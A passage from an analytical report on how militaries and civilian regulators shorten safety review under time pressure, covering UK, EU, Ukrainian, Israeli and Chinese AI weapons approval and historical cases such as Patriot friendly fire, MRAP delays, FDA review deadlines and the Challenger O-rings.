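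Outside assessments are also limited. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty, including evidence management and human-AI interaction. Their analysis identifies where teams are likely to struggle, but it doesn't measure how often they fail because it examined the policy's requirements rather than following projects through it.

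In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for buying software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). The three months apply to buying, and JSP 936 still applies to what the ministry buys. If contracts arrive sooner but the number of qualified reviewers stays the same, the delay will move from procurement to review.

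CSIS found two other gaps. First, JSP 936 requires teams to monitor a model's performance after release, but the ministry has not turned this into concrete contract terms, so a supplier may have no duty to help when a model gets worse. Second, the ministry's AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions with varied inputs and simulated opponents, is a pilot without permanent status. This kind of testing is much closer to what the vision model needs than a fixed set of photographs.

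### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates civilian AI according to risk. It does not apply to systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). Each member state decides for itself whether a military system is ready.

The word "exclusively" could suggest that a dual-use model stays within the law even in a soldier's hands. The Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but doesn't bind by itself, points the other way. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the text, which leads to these results for a vision model:

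- If a company sells the model for civilian use and an army then uses it to find tanks, the army's use falls outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the model.
- If the company markets the model for both purposes, the company must comply with the Act, but the army may still use the model for military work.
- If a police force borrows a model built for the army, the Act applies, even if the loan is temporary. The police force should make sure that the model complies.

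A civilian model may therefore reach an army with useful documents about its data and known weaknesses, but those documents describe its civilian use. The Act does not require anyone to repeat the assessment when the army gives the model a more dangerous task. The recital's justification is that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. A regulator who checks recruitment software would be a poor judge of munitions, but international law mostly prescribes the legal questions a state must answer (as Article 36 does) and leaves the engineering tests to the state.

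Critics are more worried about military systems entering civilian use. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, who argues that checking a military system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Those standards may be binding in practice, but a standard for a radar or a vehicle does not necessarily cover what a civilian regulator would want to know, such as whether the people in the training images had agreed to be included.

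EU funding complicates the division of responsibility. The European Defence Fund supports projects such as FaRADAI, an €18 million effort to develop AI that adapts to military settings with little data, but no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the projects end. Besliu contrasts this with centralized oversight by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. However, GAO found vacancies in that office's responsible AI division, so the difference may be smaller than it appears.

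### Ukraine's fast approvals

Before Ukraine simplified its procedure, approving one or two drones could take up to two years, according to Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister. In an undated Egypt Independent report, apparently from December 2022, he said that a simplified procedure had cleared seven Ukrainian-made drones in 30 days and that 19 more applications were pending. The government simplified the procedure again in October 2023. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, announced that the Defence Ministry had approved the first drones under the new rules in a few days, compared with up to several months previously (Ukrainska Pravda, *Days instead of months*, 2023).

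Part of the saving came from removing steps that had little to do with safety. The old process combined technical paperwork and tests with research into whether the armed forces needed the product, and had no fixed timetable or order, according to Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities*. Under the new process, the General Staff approves the technical requirements that drones must meet. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026) explains that in March 2026 the government also stopped requiring the state to confirm an urgent need before a product could enter the military supply catalogue. Removing that step does not reduce safety, because confirming that a drone is needed does not make it safer.

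The rules also allow approval on less evidence. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation* says officials can assess a drone or an electronic warfare device using either a report of joint testing or the characteristics that the manufacturer declares. With the second method, the ministry may approve a drone based on the manufacturer's claims about its range and resistance to jamming. Targeting software built into a drone would presumably enter service with it. The official figures count approved products but don't measure how often such software picks the wrong target.

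Some of the missing testing happens at the front. Units can now buy drones, electronic warfare equipment and parts directly, according to UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front*. A unit that keeps losing one model to jamming can order a different one, so the makers of bad drones lose sales even without a formal test report. Combat tests resistance to jamming better than most test ranges could, because the opponent is real and changes tactics.

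Frontline feedback works best for faults that are frequent and easy to see. A drone that loses its radio link on half its flights has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing ten flights without losing it. But if its software attacks the wrong vehicle on one flight in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 flights will pass without such an attack. Even when one happens, the crew may never learn what the drone hit. Frontline feedback can therefore replace much of the testing for range and reliability, but very little of the testing for rare attacks on civilians.

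At least one of Ukraine's exemptions is temporary. The Defence Ministry suspended parts of four orders on drone use until three months after martial law ends, according to its *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. Single-use drones of every class, and small drones under 15 kg, are exempt from the flight rules for state aviation. When the suspension ends, the full rules return unless someone extends the exemption, whereas waivers under the American directive don't need an end date.

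### Lavender and the sample check

On April 3, 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza for assassination, according to Fortune (2024). The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved with AI targeting, Common Dreams reported.

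According to a passage reposted by the political website iSideWith, the military tested Lavender before using it widely. Intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and found that it had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90% of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army reportedly approved sweeping use of the system, which had previously been only an auxiliary tool. Officers then had to treat its recommendations almost as orders, and were not required to check the reasons for them or the raw intelligence. According to Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

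If this account is accurate, the sample was large enough, but the way the army used the result was a problem. With 300 cases and a 90% success rate, the true rate would probably lie between about 87% and 93%. For every 1,000 people the system marked, about 100 would have been errors, and checking a target's sex would catch hardly any of the men among them. The sample also measured only whether the person belonged to Hamas, as judged by the army's own staff. It could not show who else would be in the house when the bomb fell. The 90% rate would hold only while the army kept the same criteria, since a lower threshold would add weaker cases that the sample had not covered.

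The Israeli military rejected the account, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement could be about words, because one person might call a database that ranks people a tool for analysts and another might call it an AI that identifies militants. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many recommendations they rejected could largely settle the factual dispute over the human check, but the military does not appear to have published any.

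Later reporting supports the broader claim that Israeli intelligence has used AI to identify people. Besliu writes that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, used Corsight's facial recognition and Google Photos to help identify potential targets. But the accounts of the sample check and the 90% and 20-second figures still depend on the officers' testimony.

### What is known about China

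China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons. Its general regulations on testing military equipment, in force since February 2022, provide for performance tests, operational tests and further assessment in service. This written sequence resembles the American one. No good public evidence shows how Chinese testers apply the regulations to a model that changes with each retraining, who can waive a test, or how long approval takes.

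China's diplomatic position puts few limits on its own developers. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as those with a set of features, one of which is that an attack cannot be stopped once it has begun. A tank-hunting drone whose attacks can be aborted would seem to fall outside that description, even if it often mistook buses for tanks.

In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. His call is a sign of pressure to field AI, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a review.

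Many claims about Chinese speed come from officials with spending or policies to defend. The White House, for example, cited competitors' conduct as a reason for NSPM-11. Besliu reported that the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said in January that Europe was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China, but investment is a poor guide to how well a military tests what it buys.

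### Does war shorten review?

The three countries with the most detailed accounts differ in what they gave up for speed:

| | Evidence for approval | Speed | What officials can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Performance shown in the intended conditions | Three-month buying route; no published approval times | Requirements a project cannot meet, after a risk assessment |
| Ukraine | Joint tests or the maker's declared data | Days | Joint tests, if they accept the maker's data |
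| Israel, as +972 reported | Hand-checked sample of several hundred people | About two weeks into the war | Checks on the reasons for each recommendation |

War clearly can shorten review. Ukraine's ministers cited the fighting as their reason for shortening it, and one of the country's exemptions is tied to martial law. In the Lavender account, a tool that had been only an aid became central within two weeks of the war's start. Governments can also shorten review without being at war. Britain opened its fast buying route without facing an invasion, and Hegseth told American officials to weigh risks "as if" they were at war. Government policy also affects which steps are cut first. Ukraine dropped the confirmation of need, which had little value for safety, and made some tests optional, though those could matter a great deal for safety. These cases are few and uneven, and none is a country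 at war that kept its full peacetime review, so they can't show how much of the shortening was unavoidable.

None of the countries covered here has publicly shown that it can move fast while keeping a demanding approval standard. Ukraine comes closest on speed. Its ministry must still approve a product before general use, but it can base that decision on the manufacturer's claims. Britain has the stronger standard, with named approvers and a duty to withdraw a system that misbehaves, but its fast route has been open only since April. If the British ministry reported in its next review how many systems it had refused and how long each approval took, outsiders could begin to judge whether it maintains that standard at the faster pace.

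## What happened when earlier weapons were fielded with unresolved faults?

Most military AI is too new for an inquiry to have traced an accident back to the decision to field it. Older American weapons have longer records, and official panels and auditors have examined several of them in detail. In three of the cases below, the US military fielded a weapon, or kept one in service, despite a known fault or a lack of proof that it worked. In the fourth, troops in Iraq waited about two years for vehicles that could survive a mine. Panels and auditors mostly examine programmes that have gone wrong or seem likely to, so these cases can't show how often early fielding ends badly.

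### Nuclear warheads with old wiring

Since 1968, the US standard has been that a nuclear warhead in a fire or crash should have no more than a one in a million chance of detonating prematurely. In 1972 Sandia National Laboratory developed an electrical system that could meet this standard. The parts that set off the warhead sit inside a sealed region, and power can reach them only through two switches. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other when the weapon goes through the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that an accident would have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting past either switch, so the chance of getting past both, if they are independent, would be less than one in a million. Engineers also designed a part of the firing circuit to fail early in a fire, disabling the warhead before the heat can make the switches fail.

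The first bomb with this system entered the stockpile in 1977, but many older warheads kept their old wiring. Around 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had the system, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell. The panel was most concerned about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while standing ready on runways. A fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash by another plane nearby, could have scattered plutonium or even caused a nuclear detonation.

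Insiders had raised concerns about the SRAM-A's warhead several times since 1974. A presidential task group reported in 1985 that the government had identified safety improvements for the stockpile in 1973 but had not begun to modify weapons until 1984, a delay it found "distressing". The public learned of the danger only in 1990. That May, Energy Department officials told the Senate that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three national laboratories undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990).

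The old warheads stayed in service largely because officials expected to replace them. The Pentagon's improvement programme had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new weapons. Safety can also reduce a warhead's military value, because explosives that are less likely to go off in a crash contain about two-thirds as much energy per pound and make the warhead heavier or less powerful. That trade-off doesn't explain the delay in replacing the wiring, since the panel called the new electrical system relatively simple and inexpensive. A better explanation is that nobody with enough authority pushed for the replacement. The armed service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and the Energy Department's top weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years.

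No accident followed, and the panel praised the military's record because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion and none had scattered plutonium since 1968. That record is weak evidence about the SRAM-A because it doesn't show what the warhead would have done in a runway fire. In the late 1980s, three-dimensional computer models showed that some warheads were more likely to detonate accidentally than experts had believed. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert in June 1990, after the public disclosure. By 1995 the government had resolved most of the panel's concerns, partly by retiring old weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament.

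Warheads differ from AI systems in most respects, since they sit in storage for decades and nobody retrains them. But a team that expects a better AI model next quarter has the same reason not to repair the one in use. The calculation behind the two switches also applies to AI safeguards. Suppose an armed drone has an abort button that relies on a radio link and a boundary that relies on a navigation signal, and each fails once in a thousand flights. Both will fail together once in a million flights only if their failures are independent. An enemy who jams both signals defeats both safeguards, so the chance of losing both is at least the chance of such jamming.

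### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

Patriot is an air-defence system whose radar and computers track objects in the sky, classify them and guide interceptor missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. They also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but according to the U.S. Army nobody was hurt.

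One of the faults was already familiar. Patriot exchanges coded radio signals with aircraft to identify friendly ones. The board reported that this identification system "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, so those who ran the exercises had reason to know about the fault. Congress knew of the wider problem. Earlier in 2003, the Senate Armed Services Committee expressed concern that the military had been slow to meet "longstanding" needs for identifying friendly forces, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the fault properly.

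It would have been a mistake not to deploy Patriot. Iraq did fire missiles, the coalition feared that they might carry chemical warheads, and Patriot stopped them before they did any damage. But commanders could have used Patriot with added precautions. After the war, the board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which wouldn't have needed a new identification system.

Poor identification was more dangerous because Patriot ran largely automatically. Its procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which people have little time to judge each target, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Batteries also had poor links to other air-defence systems, so a crew often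 had no second source to check. Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars in one of the two shootdowns, and as a ballistic missile in the other. An operator who trusted either label would have thought the battery or the area it defended was under attack.

The software was operating in conditions very different from those its designers had planned for. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine enemy missiles. Patriot's two mistaken engagements amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they made up 18% of its engagements because there were so few real targets. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. If Iraq had fired thousands of missiles, the same two mistakes would have been a tiny share of engagements. A trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of revealing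 an error that occurs once in 20,000 flights.

The Army changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics after the war. The board recommended giving operators more control, although a crew that checks each target will be slower against a real salvo. It also warned that the data were often too poor to establish exactly what caused the incidents.

Of the four cases, Patriot most resembles military AI. Its software labeled the targets, people deferred to those labels, and conditions differed from those the designers had in mind. Directive 3000.09 would probably exempt a similar system from senior review today, because an operator would supervise it and it would defend a site against sudden attack. Patriot had operators too, so reviewers who approve a system because a person supervises it should also check whether that person has the training, information and time to disagree with the software.

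### Missile defence before its tests

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to protect the United States from a small number of long-range nuclear missiles. Its interceptors are kept in underground silos and carry a "kill vehicle" designed to destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it in space. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to have a first version in operation in 2004. By the end of fiscal 2004, the Missile Defense Agency had interceptors in place and had upgraded its radars, according to GAO's 2005 audit, *Defense Acquisitions*.

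The system had known faults, and evidence of its performance was also missing. In its next audit, in 2006, GAO found that the agency had fielded equipment faster than planned but couldn't verify how well the system worked, because flight tests were late. Time pressure had led the agency to commit to further development before showing that the technology was mature. It delivered less equipment than planned and exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion, mostly because fielded equipment is expensive to maintain. The overrun would have been larger if the agency hadn't postponed some work.

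Anyone could learn this from GAO's reports, so outsiders knew much more than they had about the warheads. But as late as 2018, GAO found that the agency did a poor job of explaining the limits of what it delivered, and that the military users lacked "full insight" into the capabilities they were getting. A commander who overestimates the interceptors might fire too few of them, or advise a president to take a risk in a crisis because the country seems protected.

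The case for fielding early was that the country had no other defence against such missiles. Even an unreliable interceptor might stop one or make an enemy less confident of success, and engineers could improve it in its silo. But nobody was attacking the United States with these missiles in 2004, so the harm from another two years of testing depended on how likely an attack was in that time. Nobody could measure that likelihood the way a base under nightly attack can count its losses.

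The test record explains why the missing evidence was important:

- The agency attempted its first intercept in 1999, five years before the system became operational.
- In December 2010 a newer kill vehicle, called the CE-II, failed an intercept test. The agency had already begun to deliver this version, which did not hit a target in a test until June 2014.
- After three failures in a row, Congress ordered a repair plan. It arrived seven months late and lacked the detail that Congress needed to judge it, according to GAO's review, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.
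- By 2018 the system had intercepted a target representing an intercontinental missile for the first time.
- In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at one target, a test that had been delayed for 13 years, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the U.S. Military Delay a Key Missile-Defense Test*.

*More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*, written by critics of the programme at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who cite GAO, reports that the Missile Defense Agency did not plan to fix thruster and other faults in some interceptors it had deployed or was about to deploy. The agency wanted to keep to its schedule, and said it could compensate for poor reliability by launching more interceptors.

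Firing four interceptors at each warhead works only if their failures are independent. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, four independent attempts would destroy a warhead about 94% of the time. But if the interceptors share a fault, all four may miss for the same reason, and firing four may be little better than firing one. Firing four at each warhead would also leave only two of the 30 interceptors after seven warheads.

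Shared faults are an even bigger problem for AI, because every copy of a model is identical. Ten drones that run the same model may all mistake the same bus for a troop carrier, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. But software teams have less excuse for lacking test evidence. A missile test takes months to prepare and uses up an interceptor, while testers can show a vision model thousands of images in an afternoon. They can also replace the model without physically servicing the weapon.

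### The vehicles that came late

The Humvee, the standard American patrol vehicle in Iraq, had a flat bottom that took the full force of a mine. Vehicles with a V-shaped hull, which deflects the blast, had existed since the 1970s. In 1994, an American report on operations in Somalia called the Humvee a death trap even with a mine-protection kit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) concluded that the Pentagon knew of both the threat and the better vehicles before 2003 but went to war without buying enough of those vehicles.

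On February 17, 2005, commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 of the vehicles, known as MRAPs (for "mine-resistant ambush-protected"), and gave the request the highest priority. Marine buyers had already found nine possible suppliers and drawn up a plan to begin deliveries by March 2006. But in June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps ordered an armoured version of the Humvee for all Marines in Iraq. The office handling the MRAP request took this as the answer and stopped work in August, without sending the request to the council that could approve it. An information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006. The former head of the Marine Corps told the auditors he had never meant his order to stop the request.

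The Marine Corps had a reasonable defence for choosing armoured Humvees over MRAPs in 2005. Most bombs then hit vehicles from the side, where the armoured Humvee gave decent protection, and it was already in production. Insurgents began to use more bombs under vehicles in the summer of 2006, partly in response to the new armour. MRAP makers were small, and one order for 122 vehicles took 13 months to fill. The auditors replied that companies would have expanded sooner if the Pentagon had placed orders in 2005. That is probably right, but the auditors could not show how many vehicles would have reached Iraq a year earlier.

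Once the Pentagon did act, it tested the MRAP vehicles while companies were building them. It signed contracts with nine suppliers and agreed to buy at least four vehicles from each. It then placed further orders as designs passed more advanced tests, according to a GAO passage quoted in SLDinfo's *Is the MRAP Acquisition a Model for Acquisition, Rapid or Otherwise?* (2009). Four of the nine suppliers delivered late or failed to meet their contracts in the first half of 2007. By July 2008, about 6,600 vehicles were in use, and Congress had provided more than $22 billion for over 15,000, GAO reported.

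GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) called the MRAP programme's approach successful, although GAO had criticized the missile defence programme for also building and testing at the same time. The different verdicts are easy to defend. The MRAP programme used only proven technology and set few requirements, so tests were likely to find problems that a factory could correct, whereas the Missile Defense Agency was still finding out whether its basic design worked.

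How many lives the vehicles saved is disputed. Bombs had killed 2,145 American troops and wounded nearly 21,000 in Iraq by November 2008, according to the Center for Public Integrity, so even modestly better protection could have made a large difference. The published comparisons vary widely:

| Source | Claim |
|---|---|
| Inspector General | Marines' risk of death or injury is four to five times lower in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee |
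| Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense | Troops in an MRAP are 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in a Humvee |
| Diplomatic Courier | Casualty rates of 6% in MRAPs and 22% in armoured Humvees |
| Rohlfs and Sullivan, economists | No large reduction in deaths beyond what armoured Humvees achieved |

Carter's claim, reported by Breaking Defense (2012), could be literally true only if at least 93% of people in Humvees died in such explosions. He probably meant that troops in MRAPs were 14 times less likely to die. The Inspector General gave no method for the figure of four to five, which is close to the ratio in Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math*. There, the casualty rate in armoured Humvees is a little under four times the rate in MRAPs.

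The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared monthly deaths in army units with the types of vehicle each unit had. They found that MRAPs were not worth their much higher price. Their result could be right even if an MRAP protects people much better in any given explosion. A unit with safer vehicles may patrol more dangerous roads, and insurgents may respond with larger bombs. Total deaths also include soldiers who died on foot, which makes any effect of the vehicles harder to detect. Bertuca (2012), in *MRAP Money*, quotes the economists' estimate that infantry units saved one life for every seven "medium" vehicles, the class that includes armoured Humvees. If they are right, the armoured Humvee was a good choice in 2005, and the wait for MRAPs did less harm than the Pentagon's figures suggest.

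The wait occurred because the request stopped in an office that neither approved nor refused it, not because of safety testing. Skipping tests would not have brought the vehicles to Iraq any sooner, so the case is poor evidence for less testing. It does support setting deadlines for decisions and escalating unanswered requests, as the counter-drone memo of 2026 requires.

An AI programme could copy the staged orders by trying several models on a small scale and expanding the use of those that pass. Because software is so easy to copy, the programme would have to limit what a model may do, for example by at first letting it sort images but not nominate targets. Buyers would also have less reason for confidence at the start, since the V-shaped hull had been in use for about 30 years and a frontier model may be a month old.

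### Repairs, warnings and threats

The MRAP case is also one of continued use, because troops went on driving Humvees with a known weakness while they waited. That makes it possible to compare all four:

| Weapon in use | Could engineers repair the fault after fielding? | Did the users know of it? | Was the threat present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older nuclear warheads | Yes, but they did not start until 1984 | Officials did; it is unclear what bomber crews knew | The rival was real, but an attack was only a possibility |
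| Patriot | Yes, but not in the 30 days of the campaign | It had appeared in exercises, but crews learned to trust the software | Yes |
| Missile defence interceptors | Yes, but the agency left some faults in place | Not fully, even in 2018 | No, it was a forecast |
| Humvees | Only partly, because extra armour did not give enough protection from below | Yes, and commanders asked for a replacement | Yes |

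Early use was much easier to justify when the threat was already present. Patriot and the armoured Humvee both protected people from attacks that were already happening, and withdrawing either would have left troops worse off. Weighing delay against harm works best in such cases because someone can count the losses. When a threat is only predicted, the forecast often comes from the people who want to field the system.

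An obligation to repair faults mattered more than the technical ability to do so. The warheads and the interceptors could be repaired, but both programmes gave priority to new production. Software is easier to repair than either, so a promise to fix a model after release sounds more believable, but it still means little unless someone has the money, a deadline and the authority to restrict the model until the repair is done. Repairing the software alone may not be enough, since Patriot's operators also needed new training.

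Warning users is cheaper than repairing a weapon, but it helps only those who can act on the warning. A bomber crew that knew about the SRAM-A's wiring could have done little except take more care around fires. Their commanders could have taken the missile off alert, though this would have left fewer weapons ready in a crisis. Cheney ordered this in June 1990, 16 years after the first recorded concerns, and it required no new hardware.

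## What do deadlines do to safety review in civilian and dual-use programmes?

Four weapons cases are too few to show how often hurried decisions go wrong. Drug regulators make many more decisions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new medicines under deadlines since 1992. It publishes the date of each approval and many of the safety problems that follow, so researchers can compare hundreds of decisions. The Space Shuttle, pathogen research and the Boeing 737 MAX involved fewer decisions, but investigators recorded them in more detail.

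### Drug reviews against the clock

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. People with AIDS had the strongest complaint, since many died while drugs were still under review. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Drug companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat a disease that has no satisfactory treatment or improve significantly on existing drugs. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

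*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its drug review targets. Once a drug's deadline had passed, the drug could no longer count toward the target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry. Approvals bunched just before the deadline and thinned out after it, as they would if the deadline influenced reviewers. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. When the limit for ordinary drugs fell from 12 months to 10, their peak moved to the tenth month.

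Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 whether these last-minute approvals were worse decisions. They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012 on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The table gives the odds ratios, where 3 means that the odds of the event were three times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline as for other drugs.

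| Event after approval | 2008 article, as first published | 2012 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| End of sales of at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The ratios are imprecise because these events are rare. In the 2012 analysis, the 95% range for the withdrawal ratio is about 1.5 to 32.

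These figures measure the effect of deadlines on reviewers, which is different from the effect of speed. A priority drug approved in its third month was reviewed faster than one approved in its sixth, but it belongs to the comparison group, which had the better safety record. Reviewers who finish early have probably answered their questions, while those who finish in the last week may have run out of time. Among the 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent after approvals close to a deadline, but less than half as frequent after reviews of under 200 days.

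Deadlines may do their damage at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time in the last stages, when they consult outside advisers and settle the drug's label, which lists its warnings and the patients who should not take it. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA was less likely to send a drug to an advisory committee once it worked under deadlines. A rushed reviewer could therefore be right to approve a drug but get its warnings wrong. For the Army's vision model, the equivalent mistake would be approving a good model without ruling out its use in rain.

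### How strong is the drug evidence?

The FDA disputed the 2008 article, and Carpenter admitted mistakes in the data but stood by his conclusion. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*, his corrected figures show severe safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result.

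In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis also contains clear errors and omits obvious confounding variables, other differences between the drugs that could explain the result. After correcting for both, they found the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also criticized the 2008 article while working at the FDA, so they had a reason to defend the agency, but other researchers can check their objections against the data.

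Difficulty is one plausible confounder, because reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the deadline. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, gives some support to this idea. Among 260 drugs approved after October 2013, those reviewed for more than 400 days needed a first safety action much sooner after approval, in about a sixth of the time taken by drugs with shorter reviews. The riskier drugs probably took longer to review, since a long review doesn't make a drug dangerous. But difficulty can't explain why the peak in approvals moved when the deadline did. The comparison group also included the drugs that missed their deadlines, which were presumably among the hardest and would have made the group's safety record look worse.

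There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. The evidence that they made those decisions worse is suggestive but disputed, and it does not account for the benefit to patients of getting useful drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that, because of this benefit, the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

Regulators also rush when no rule sets a date. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. The December surge was larger in years with few earlier approvals, and drugs approved in those busy Decembers had even more reports of harm than other December drugs. December drugs were no more novel than others,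 and companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. Reports of harm are a rough measure of safety because a widely used drug attracts more of them even if it is safe.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the lives that the same drugs saved. A rush could help if regulators are generally too cautious, but Cohen and colleagues add that this would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not only in December. Their results suggest that an office can create a deadline just by counting its output. Under Hegseth's January memo, the leaders of the Pentagon's pace-setting projects face such a deadline every month, when they report on their speed.

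### A faster clock with fewer reviewers

The FDA recently promised approval in as little as one month for medicines that supported "U.S. national interests", under its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. Ordinary reviews took six to ten months. Managers told some staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps, according to *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. But officials delayed two other reviews in the programme, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

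The FDA appeared to have quietly paused its speedy review programme by November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs that month and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

In 1992, by contrast, Congress gave the FDA review deadlines together with money for more reviewers. The disputed figures on drug safety therefore come from a fairly favourable case. The Pentagon set its 10-day and 30-day limits in 2026 after cutting its main office for overseeing operational tests, so those limits resemble the voucher programme more than the 1992 law.

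Refusing is also easier at the FDA than under the counter-drone memo. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time can turn an application down, which often sends the work back to the company and does little harm to the agency's reputation. The memo requires a signed explanation only for a refusal, so a deadline is more likely to push a reviewer toward approval.

### The night before Challenger

The Space Shuttle was a civilian programme that also carried military satellites. After the Shuttle's test flights ended in 1982, NASA considered flying as often as once a week. It lowered the target several times but in 1985 still projected 24 flights a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA had not provided enough resources for its schedule. Even the nine flights of 1985 strained the system, and technicians were taking parts from one shuttle so that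 another could fly.

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. NASA later classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after more serious erosion, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches until the problem was resolved. The manager responsible for the boosters then waived the constraint for each of the six shuttle flights before Challenger's last.

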